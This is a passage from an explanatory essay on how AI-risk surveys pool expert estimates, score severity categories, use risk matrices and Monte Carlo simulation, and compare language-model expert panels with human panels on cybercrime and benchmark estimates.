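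When groups disagree by a factor of ten, there is a strong case for publishing a separate figure for each. Nobody on the panel holds the pooled estimate of 5.5%, and it hides the most useful finding, that two kinds of specialists see the problem very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute already reports experts and superforecasters separately. But readers may pick the number they like, and a panel cut into many small groups will produce some odd figures by chance. Organisers should therefore name the groups before they collect the answers.

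Someone who has to act may still need one number, but often the exact weights won't change the decision. If one group estimates the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, a regulator who requires safeguards for any risk above 0.5% would require them under either estimate, and one whose limit is 15% would not require them under either. With a limit of 5%, the decision depends on which group the regulator trusts more. Averaging the two estimates would still involve that choice, because the regulator has to weight each group, but would make it harder to see.

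## How do risk categories and their scores change the result?

After deciding how much weight to give each expert, the organisers turn the answers into a headline such as "high risk" or "3.5 out of 5". This involves up to four choices, and the experts usually make none of them. The organisers name the categories, such as negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They set the cut-offs, which are the numbers of deaths or dollars that separate one category from the next. They give each category a numerical score so they can average the answers. If a risk can cause several kinds of harm, they also choose a rule for combining the harms into one index.

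The MIT Delphi study scored its five levels of severity from 1 to 5. The notes to *Severity × Likelihood*, MIT FutureTech's online chart of the results, show how average severity is calculated, using a made-up risk rated 20% negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each share by its level's score gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to 2.55. This scoring treats the five levels as evenly spaced.

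### How scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose a panel gives these answers for three risks. The last two columns show the average when the categories are scored 1 to 5, and when they are scored 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Scores 1 to 5 | Scores 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 3.50 | 2,782 |
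| B | 2% | 10% | 38% | 36% | 14% | 3.50 | 1,799 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 3.15 | 3,167 |

With scores of 1 to 5, A and B tie and C looks mildest. A and B also both have a 50% chance of severe or worse harm, so a reader who saw only the scores and this percentage would think them equally bad, although A is nearly twice as likely as B to end in catastrophe. With the steeper scores, C looks worst.

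With scores of 1 to 5, the step from severe to catastrophic harm counts the same as the step from negligible to minor. An even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm then averages 3, the same as certain substantial harm. On MIT's scale, this makes a 50% chance of more than a million deaths no worse than a certainty of 1 to 99 casualties, which few people would accept. MIT's financial cut-offs mostly rise by a factor of 100 from one level to the next, so even scores that rise tenfold per level mostly increase more slowly than the financial losses.

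The steeper scores also have a drawback, because about 90% of A's total comes from its catastrophic share, the part of the answer that experts know least about. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel disagreed most about the extremes. Average severity clustered around "substantial", but experts gave very different probabilities to catastrophe. If the panel puts five percentage points on catastrophic that belong on severe, A's tenfold total is 450 too high, while its 1-to-5 average is only 0.05 too high.

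The weighting can also fall between these two extremes. If each level counts for *k* times the level below, A is ahead of B for any *k* above 1. C overtakes B when *k* passes about 1.7, and overtakes A at about 2.8. C therefore ranks first for anyone who thinks each level is at least three times as bad as the one below, whatever the exact factor.

If one risk has at least as large a share as another at or above every severity level, it ranks at least as high under any scores that rise with severity. None of the three risks meets this condition against another. B has a larger share than A at substantial or worse (88% against 80%) but a smaller share at catastrophic, while C has the largest share at catastrophic and the smallest at substantial or worse. Ranking them therefore requires a judgment about how far apart the levels are, not just their order.

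MIT's published results contain a similar tie. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have an average severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%. Power centralisation has a slightly lower average severity than competitive dynamics, at 3.47, but a higher chance of catastrophe, at 18.0%. With tenfold scores, competitive dynamics could make up its 4.9-point gap with dangerous capabilities only if its share at severe were about 49 points higher, which is very unlikely.

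The gap between the two catastrophic shares is uncertain, though, because their 95% intervals overlap and only 68 experts rated competitive dynamics, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. A second panel might well find a smaller gap, or averages that are no longer tied.

### Merged categories and moved cut-offs

The MIT study's headline counts only catastrophic harm, while the online chart adds the percentages for substantial, severe and catastrophic harm and plots the total as "likelihood". The two measures rank the three invented risks in opposite orders. Catastrophic harm alone gives C 30%, A 25% and B 14%, while the total gives B 88%, A 80% and C 60%.

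MIT FutureTech plots this likelihood against average severity and describes the upper-right corner as needing immediate attention. Both coordinates come from the same five shares, although the chart appears to combine two separate judgements. C would be lowest on both axes despite having the greatest chance of catastrophe. The merged measure also has a low threshold, since "substantial" starts at a single casualty or a loss of $1 million anywhere in the world over five years.

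Merging categories before averaging can break a tie in either direction. If the analysts merge severe with catastrophic and score the remaining four levels from 1 to 4, B averages 3.36 and A averages 3.25. If they merge negligible with minor instead, A averages 2.55 and B averages 2.52.

Moving a cut-off has a similar effect. Imagine that "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, and that many experts expect risk B to cause losses just below that. Of B's 36 points on severe, 15 are for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, while only 5 of A's 25 are. If the organisers lower the cut-off to $10 billion, B's chance of catastrophe jumps from 14% to 29% and A's rises from 25% to 30%. A large difference between the risks has almost disappeared, and no expert has changed their mind. (The MIT team moved the same cut-off the other way after its pilot.)

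Organisers also choose the threshold used in the headline. With pragmatic mitigations, five of MIT's 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the highest figure was 12%. The same answers would have supported the headline "all 24 risks" with a threshold of 5%, or "no risks" with a threshold of 13%. Saeri and colleagues say they used 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not as an objective threshold, but counting the risks that reach it makes it look like one.

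*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also uses cut-offs for probabilities. Each likelihood level covers a tenfold range, and the top one runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. An 11% chance therefore gets the same level as a 95% chance, but a different level from a 9% chance. Wide bands make sense when nobody can tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 5,000, but they lose more information near the top of the scale, where the difference between 11% and 95% would change almost any decision.

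### Several kinds of harm in one index

Suppose risk D scores 5 for deaths, 1 for financial loss and 1 for damage to democracy, while risk E scores 3 for each. With equal weights, D averages 2.3 and E averages 3, so E looks worse. If deaths get 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, D averages 3.4 and looks worse than E. The two tie when deaths get half the weight, so their ranking depends on the choice of weights, which is a value judgement rather than a factual estimate.

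MIT's researchers avoided weights by telling experts to choose the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, according to MIT FutureTech. Under this rule, D scores 5 and E scores 3. Mild harm in one area can't lower the score for a disaster in another, which seems right for catastrophic risks. But a risk that is severe in all ten areas of harm gets the same level as one that is severe in a single area. The area with the easiest cut-off to reach also has a lot of influence on the result.

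Other indices multiply different features of a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a formula that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 as likelihood × severity × observability. In the expanded version, severity is the hazard's duration plus its speed of onset, and observability reflects how hard the hazard is to detect and predict. The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, although according to the accompanying text a localised hazard scores lowest. A sudden fault that affects one office could therefore score higher than a slow harm that affects a whole country.

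Even with a better measure of severity, multiplying the factors would give some very different hazards the same score. If each of the three factors runs from 1 to 4, a frequent, trivial and hidden hazard scores 16 (4 × 1 × 4), and so does a rare, disastrous and hidden one (1 × 4 × 4).

*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes an index that also works when analysts can rank harms by severity but have no figures for losses. For ranked data it matches the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk, and for numerical data it behaves like the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. This is useful where any dollar figures would be invented. However, the index still gives a single score for each set of ranked answers, so scoring risks like A, B and C requires an assumption about the spacing of the levels.

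### What readers understand by "likely"

Readers of a published label may not know the cut-offs behind it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports that contained the words "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers then compared each person's range with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% overlaps it by 10 points out of a combined span of 19, a match of 53%.

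The average match was 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets after the words. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers opened such a table only about one time in eight.

That earlier experiment used sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Another problem is that the IPCC's definitions overlap. "Likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%, so an outcome with a 95% chance fits both. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that the IPCC typically prints the definitions in a separate appendix. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to choose cut-offs that don't overlap and that match how the public already uses the words, and to put a range of numbers beside every use.

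"High risk" is probably harder to interpret than "likely", because it combines likelihood with severity and the reader has to guess both. The two guesses also affect each other, since people read a probability word differently depending on how bad the outcome is. Without a number, "experts see a high risk of catastrophe" could describe a panel that said 3% or one that said 60%.

### Risk matrices and their critics

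A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually with cells coloured green, yellow and red. Governments and companies use these grids in areas as different as terrorism and building projects. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

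The ratings are least reliable when the more likely risks tend to be the less severe ones. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood into high and low at 50%, and losses at $50 million. It would rate a 60% chance of losing $15 million as "medium", because only the likelihood is high, and a 40% chance of losing $35 million as "low", because both are low. But the expected losses are $9 million and $14 million, so the "low" risk is larger. Cox shows that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for groups of risks like this, because following it would give worse results than choosing at random.

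AI harms often have this pattern. Fraud is common and most individual cases are small, while an engineered epidemic would be rare and enormous. The matrix's ratings are much more reliable when likelihood and severity rise together, because both then rank the risks similarly.

Many organisations also multiply the two level numbers, which adds another distortion. If each level on both scales is ten times the one below, a risk at likelihood 1 and severity 5 has the same expected harm as one at likelihood 3 and severity 3. Multiplying the numbers gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second, which makes the rare disaster look much less important. Adding them correctly ranks the two risks as equal, with a score of 6 each.

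JPT's *Risk management*, a review of risk matrices in the oil industry, found inconsistent colouring in most of the papers it examined, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. According to the review, there is no scientific method for setting the ranges, so many practitioners copy them from their company's guidance.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, says that matrices keep a workshop focused, direct attention to the largest risks and prompt discussion that may be more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, Talbot agrees that their findings are mostly valid within their scope, but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs reveals little about how people use matrices in practice. This defence is reasonable for a matrix used in a meeting, where someone can ask why a risk is red, but weaker for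 one in a published report, whose readers often see only the colours.

Wolters Kluwer, a business-information company, argues by contrast that the time people spend in meetings debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping how accidents could happen and checking the safeguards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Cox drew a milder conclusion, that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

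*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets out a framework for weather warnings that is meant to make risk-matrix ratings coherent and let forecasters check them against what happened. A panel on AI catastrophe could borrow the coherent definitions, but it couldn't check its ratings the same way because it lacks the many past events that weather services have.

Better labels also help people compare risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the second, everyone learned that each level on the scale was five times the previous one. Some people saw the levels numbered from 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Out of 18 questions comparing risks, those with the plain numbers answered an average of 7.6 correctly, and those with the fivefold numbers answered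 10.4. The advantage remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis.

Even the better group got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The participants came from the general public, and professionals might do better. Still, the experiment suggests that a sentence explaining that the levels are unequal isn't enough if the numbers beside them look equal.

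### Coarse labels or full distributions

Coarse categories are easier for experts to use and avoid implying that a panel can tell a 17% risk from an 18% one. A shared scale also lets organisers compare risks as different as fraud and bioweapons. Five levels seem a sensible choice for a first sorting of MIT's 24 risks.

But even if experts answer in coarse categories, the organisers can publish the full distribution of answers. Readers can use it to calculate an average, a merged category or a label, and they couldn't recover it from a label alone. MIT's results page lets readers switch between the share for the catastrophic level or any other level, the average and the whole distribution. The page's only average uses scores of 1 to 5, but the study's data are public, so readers can apply other scores themselves.

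Most readers won't do this. Organisers can save them the trouble with a sensitivity table, which shows how the result changes under other reasonable choices. For risks A, B and C, it would look like this:

| Choice | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | A and B (3.50) | – | C (3.15) |
| Each level counts double the last | A (7.55) | C (7.20) | B (6.86) |
| Each level counts five times the last | C (211) | A (196) | B (143) |
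| Each level counts ten times the last | C (3,167) | A (2,782) | B (1,799) |
| Share at catastrophic | C (30%) | A (25%) | B (14%) |
| Share at severe or worse | A and B (50%) | – | C (45%) |
| Share at substantial or worse | B (88%) | A (80%) | C (60%) |

Different readers need different rows. An official who plans for national emergencies should probably look at the catastrophic share and start with C. An insurer who expects to pay many medium-sized claims might care more about B, which is the most likely to cause at least substantial harm. The organisers could publish a single ranking if one risk came first in every row. Since the order changes so much here, they should name their main measure before they collect the answers, so that nobody can suspect them of picking the row that makes the most striking headline.

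## What can a panel generated from chosen probabilities show?

The pooling rules and category scores described so far work just as well on answers that no person gave. The simplest way to get such answers is to generate a panel at random. The author doesn't have to invite or brief any experts, and a few lines of code produce a chart that looks like survey results.

### Thirty draws from four probabilities

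Suppose the author wants 30 "experts" to rate an AI harm as low, moderate, high or critical, and decides that these answers should have probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. For each expert, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the answer:

| Answer | Chosen probability | Random number | Expected count out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Below 0.10 | 3 |
| Moderate | 30% | 0.10 to 0.40 | 9 |
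| High | 40% | 0.40 to 0.80 | 12 |
| Critical | 20% | Above 0.80 | 6 |

The program then counts the answers and plots them. Fewer than one run in 100 gives exactly the expected counts. By the standard-error formula given earlier, the critical share typically differs from the expected 20% by about 7 points. It is 30% or more in about one run in eight, and 10% or less in about one in eight, so an author who wants a more alarming chart can probably get one by running the program a few more times.

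Apart from this noise, the chart shows only the probabilities the author chose. If the author sets the chance of a high or critical answer at 60% and the chart shows 63%, the extra three points are random variation. The calculation uses no information about the harm itself, so the program would give the same answers if the author changed the chart's title from "AI-enabled cyberattacks" to a different harm.

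At best, the four probabilities are one person's informed guess at how experts would answer. Such a guess can be worth publishing, but the author can state it in a sentence, with reasons, so that readers know it comes from one person.

### Why 10,000 draws add no evidence

With 10,000 draws instead of 30, the 95% interval for "high or critical" shrinks to about one point either side of 60%. A second author, who moves ten points of probability from moderate to critical, gets an equally precise 70%. These are the intervals when the draws come out exactly as expected:

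| Draws | Original probabilities | Ten points moved to critical |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42–78% | 54–86% |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | 67–73% |
| 10,000 | 59–61% | 69–71% |

At 30 draws, the two panels look compatible, but at 10,000 they seem to contradict each other. They differ only because the two authors chose different probabilities, and neither author has learned anything about AI or about experts.

The interval shows only how much the result would change if the program ran again, which statisticians call Monte Carlo error. It leaves out input uncertainty, which comes from having too little data behind the assumptions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which simulated answers average 60% when the true figure is 40%. With a handful of draws, the interval is wide enough to include the true figure, but from about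 18 draws on it is too narrow. A bigger simulated panel can therefore be worse than a small one, because its interval is narrower around the wrong figure.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many randomly chosen people one would have to ask to match the accuracy of such a guess. Across 961 survey questions, mostly on public opinion, predicting an equal share for every answer was about as accurate as asking four people. Drawing 10,000 answers from those equal shares would still be about as accurate as asking four people.

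More draws do help in other calculations. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) estimate π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging a formula over random numbers. Two runs with 100 numbers gave 0.816 and 0.773, while two with 10,000 gave 0.785 and 0.787. The assumptions had already fixed the answer, and the draws were a way of finding it. The generated panel's answer is also fixed in advance, but its author can find it by adding 40% and 20%. Beisbart and Norton conclude that a Monte Carlo simulation is an elaborate argument, which yields knowledge of the world only if someone put that knowledge into its assumptions.

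*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes this view, arguing that simulations are better seen as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly run on the wrong kind of system. The dispute makes little difference for generated panels, because a surrogate is informative only if it resembles the real system in the relevant way, and whoever chose the probabilities has not checked them against any expert's answers.

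A large number of draws also makes significance tests meaningless. Say the author tests whether a majority of the "experts" chose high or critical, and 60% did. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if opinion were evenly split) is about 0.27 with 30 draws, 0.05 with 100 and less than one in a billion with 1,000. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues object that modellers can choose the p-value by choosing the number of runs, and already know whether a difference exists because they programmed it. In one of their examples, a test on about 24,000 simulated outcomes for a rocky reef gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for the effect of how lobsters feed, but the modellers looked at the results and concluded that the effect was small.

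An expert's answer and a random draw could both have come out differently, but the draw varies only by luck, whereas the answer depends on what the expert knows. Each extra expert on a human panel can therefore bring in something the organisers didn't know, although less if the experts share the same mistakes. When Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, for example, the answers could surprise them, and the high rating for environmental harm may well have done so.

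People can also object to a bad number. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert argued that all three were wrong. This was a small test with one reviewer, but a random-number generator provides no such check.

### Correlations, expert types and random weights

An author might try to make the panel more realistic. The table shows what three common refinements do to the critical share in a panel of 30:

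| Refinement | Average critical share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7.3 points |
| Two types: 12 worried experts (35% critical) and 18 sceptics (10% critical) | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Answers with a correlation of 0.3 | 20% | 22.7 points |
| A random weight between 0 and 1 for each expert | 20% | 8.4 points |

All three versions change the noise but leave the average where the author put it. In the version with two types, one group is far more worried than the other, which looks like a finding, but the author wrote that gap into the program. The correlated version accounts for the fact that real experts share mistakes, and its interval stays wide even with 10,000 draws. But the author also chose the 0.3, and a different value would have given a different width.

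Other refinements can move the average, but then the author has chosen the new average too. The number of choices also grows quickly as a model gains parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairwise correlations, while one with ten has 45. Participants in their workshop worried that extra detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is poor. This concern applies most strongly to a generated panel with no evidence behind it.

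The conclusion changes if the author estimates the four probabilities from real answers. If those answers come from 30 people, the output contains information from those 30 people and no more, however many answers the program draws. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, openly resampled the first-round answers of 23 experts in healthcare quality into two larger samples to study how stable the results were. The 23 had similar training, and resampling cannot add a view that none of them held.

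### Legitimate uses of generated answers

Generated data are useful for answering questions about a method. *Tidy simulation* (2025) describes statistical simulations as experiments on methodological questions, with data sampled from a known process. Because the researcher knows the process, they can tell whether the method gave the right answer.

The most practical use is testing analysis code before the real answers arrive. If organisers run 10,000 draws from the example through their program and get 40% for "high or critical" instead of 60%, they have probably reversed the category codes. They can also generate 1,000 panels of 30 and count how many of the program's 95% intervals contain 60%. If only 800 do, the intervals are too narrow. The generator also works well for teaching, since students who run it ten times can see how much a small panel's results vary even when the chosen probabilities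 stay the same.

Researchers can test a pooling rule in the same way. For instance, they can generate estimates around a known value, change a tenth of them to simulate experts misreading the question, and compare how far the mean and the median fall from the known value.

Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, did something similar with measures of agreement. They simulated a three-round Delphi study in which the first scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were completely random. In later rounds, each simulated expert moved towards the average of a nearby cluster of scores:

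new score = *c* × cluster average + (1 − *c*) × old score

Here *c* measures conformity, from 0 for an expert who never moves to 1 for one who adopts the cluster's average. With *c* at 0.5, an expert at 9 whose cluster averages 7 moves to 8. Birko and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times. Raising *c* from 0 to 1 changed the share of expert pairs who gave the same score by up to 48 percentage points, even though the first answers did not reflect any opinions.

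This is a useful warning for people who run real Delphi studies, because it shows that conformity alone can produce a consensus. Increasing the panel from 6 to 50 experts also changed the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the answers, by up to about 3.6 points on the ten-point scale. A study that declares consensus when this range is small could therefore reach a different conclusion just because it recruited more people. These results don't show how much real experts conform, which researchers would have to measure in real panels.

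Resampling real answers can also help organisers decide how many people to recruit. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, used three health-research surveys with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 20 to 500 and checked how many items kept the same median rating as in the full survey. On average, samples of 20 matched 68% of the medians and samples of 60 matched 81%. Going from 80 to 160 people added only about three percentage points. These results show how stable the medians are, not how accurate they are. They are still much better evidence than a generator with made-up probabilities could give, because the amount of disagreement came from real people.

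*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) advises researchers to explain how they generated the data and to report the Monte Carlo error, whatever the simulation's purpose. They can reduce that error by running the program more times, but they should not treat the runs as respondents.

### Carrying real estimates through a risk model

Monte Carlo methods can also help assess the risk itself when the inputs are real judgements. Murray and colleagues asked nine experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies for a study of AI-assisted cybercrime. Each expert answered IDEA's four-part question up to 50 times, once for each combination of risk factor and level of AI ability.

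The analysts turned these answers into a distribution of yearly losses as follows:

1. They fitted a curve to each answer. For probabilities they used a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, and for quantities such as the number of attackers they used a related curve with adjustable limits.
2. The program picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
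3. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times and collects the results.

Picking one expert at a time, rather than a separate expert for each factor, can change the average loss substantially. For example, one expert might expect 100 attackers, 10 attempts each, a 2% chance of success and $50,000 of damage per success, which comes to $1 million a year. Another might expect 300 attackers, 20 attempts each, a 5% chance and $100,000, which comes to $30 million. The average of their totals is $15.5 million. If the program instead picked an expert separately for each factor, 14 of the 16 possible combinations would match neither expert's beliefs, and the average loss would fall to about $7.9 million.

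This procedure uses random numbers for arithmetic that would be difficult by hand, since multiplying several uncertain quantities rarely gives a simple formula. Each input comes from a person who considered the question, so a reader can trace the total back to particular answers and see why it changes when an expert revises an estimate. The number of experts stays at nine, even if the program makes a million draws.

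The analysts' choices still affect the result. They choose the shape of the curves and treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues warn that their approach probably underestimates the total risk when rare attacks cause enormous losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

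The same procedure would work on invented estimates, and its output would look no different. Even in this study, the human panel estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine attack scenarios, while a language model supplied estimates for the others. Readers can therefore infer little about a figure's value from the label "Monte Carlo simulation" unless they also know where the inputs came from.

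## How closely do language-model panels match human experts?

Language-model panels have given probabilities close to those of human experts in several tests. They have matched people less well on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attacks in a year, and their answers usually vary much less than human answers do. Prompting a model to play five experts may therefore give a reasonable central estimate but a misleading impression of how many independent opinions support it.

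### How a language-model panel works

Lorenz and Fritz call their method Scalable Delphi. It follows the steps of a Delphi study, with a language model in every role:

1. The organisers write the question and gather the evidence, such as figures on how often attacks succeed without AI.
2. They write the personas. The five for cyber risk included a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
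3. A program sends the question and evidence to the model once per persona. Each time, the model returns an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason.
4. In a separate call, the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and arguments without attributing them to anyone.
5. The program adds this summary to each persona's next prompt, and the model revises or confirms that persona's estimate.
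6. The program pools the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or the median.

SaferAI's panel was simpler. Murray and colleagues used five personas and one round, because a second round had made little difference to the estimates in early trials.

The main attraction of language-model panels is that they save time and money. SaferAI's human experts had to answer up to 50 questions twice, which took weeks or months. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, in under 11 minutes for about $11. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human experts, and thought the simulated ones should go through the same kind of structured process.

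Unlike a random-number generator, a language-model panel can also provide information its organisers didn't have. The model is trained on reports, articles and technical documents that contain information about the subject, and its answers change with the evidence in the prompt.

Lorenz and Fritz tested this with hacking benchmarks, which are sets of exercises for AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and asked for the missing number. When they also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. (Guessing the average of the visible rates tends to give a negative correlation, because hiding a strong agent's rate lowers that average.) With the names and descriptions restored, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92.

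Memory of published scores doesn't explain this result. When the researchers asked for each agent's Cybench score without showing the models any other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. When the same models worked as panels with the full evidence, they were off by 4.5 and 4.9 points.

### Accuracy where the answer is known

These are the results with full evidence for the two models, which were among the most advanced when they came out:

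| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did much better than the simple guess. The BountyBench correlations slightly overstate their skill, though, because that benchmark mixes easy and hard kinds of task. Agents fixed between 25% and 90% of the software flaws in it but detected at most 12.5% of them. Using only the average for each kind of task as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

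Their ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these as calibrated intervals, since the prompt asked for a plausible range without a confidence level. Still, a range that misses the true value at least a fifth of the time is a poor guide to what is plausible. Human experts are often overconfident too, but they state their confidence in each range when they answer IDEA's fourth question.

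It is also much easier to predict an AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents than to estimate how many criminals will use AI next year. For most of the predictions, the panels had seen scores both above and below the correct answer. Their largest error on CyberGym was for a hidden agent that scored higher than every agent they had seen. Questions about future AI likewise often concern systems more capable than any in the evidence.

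### Ransomware estimates from people and models

SaferAI's December 2025 study of AI-assisted cybercrime allows a direct comparison on a question about AI risk. Murray and colleagues asked five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, the same ransomware questions that their nine human experts had answered.

The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker completes a particular step, were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

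Total risk is a product of these factors, so the gaps multiply. If two of the quantities are 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure. Small gaps can also compound. If six probabilities are each 6% lower, the chance of completing all six steps is 31% lower. In SaferAI's full risk model, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the personas' answers did, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, even though the two groups' probabilities matched closely.

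The model's narrow ranges can lower the total even when its best guesses are higher. For quantities, SaferAI used a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, with a mean of $2.4 million. If a persona judges that AI will make attacks slightly worse, it might give a most likely value of $1.1 million and a range from $0.8 million to $1.6 million, which has a mean of $1.1 million. The most likely damage has risen by 10%, but the mean has more than halved because the upper limit fell from $10 million to $1.6 million.

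Something like this happened in two of the eight scenarios for which SaferAI had only model estimates, one on espionage and one on ransomware attacks against large companies. In both, the results suggested that current AI reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower ranges and partly to the model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder the attackers.

The human experts' ranges also had longer tails for more capable hypothetical AIs, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The model's ranges showed no such pattern. Some of its estimates even fell when the AI became more capable, although the model had been told that the better AI could do everything the weaker one could. The experts may have found it easier to stay consistent because they saw all the ability levels at once.

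### Different models, different biases

It would be convenient if language models always underestimated quantities, because organisers could then scale the answers up. But Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with two other models and found that the bias depends on the model. These are the final medians for the most capable AI in the study:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
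|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities tended to be lower than the human experts', while Opus 4.1's were far higher, even though the same company made both models. Opus 4.1's total is about 13 times the human total and 19 times GPT-5.1's. The written reasons don't explain the difference. Both models listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but one model's answers implied that AI could nearly triple the number of attackers, while the other's implied an 18-fold increase.

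GPT-5.1 looks close to the human experts here partly because the table shows medians. The first-round means were further apart, at 52 attackers for the human panel and 27 for GPT-5.1, because some of the human experts gave much higher answers than the rest.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's earlier workshop on malware, in which two groups of experts had reached different conclusions. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from group A's and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from group B's on average. Nobody has established which group was right, so GPT-5.1's closeness to group A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

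### An ambiguous question

One gap between the human and model estimates arose because they started from different baselines. SaferAI's worksheet for ransom payments listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The human experts started from $550,000 and estimated how AI would change it. With both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

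The feedback round made Opus 4.1's results worse. Only one persona had interpreted the question as intended, and it had answered $575,000. After the mediator noted in its summary that one estimate was much higher than the rest, that persona lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." This removed the only sign that the others had misunderstood the question. In the starfish exercise described earlier, by contrast, the outlier was wrong and discussion brought the group closer to the truth.

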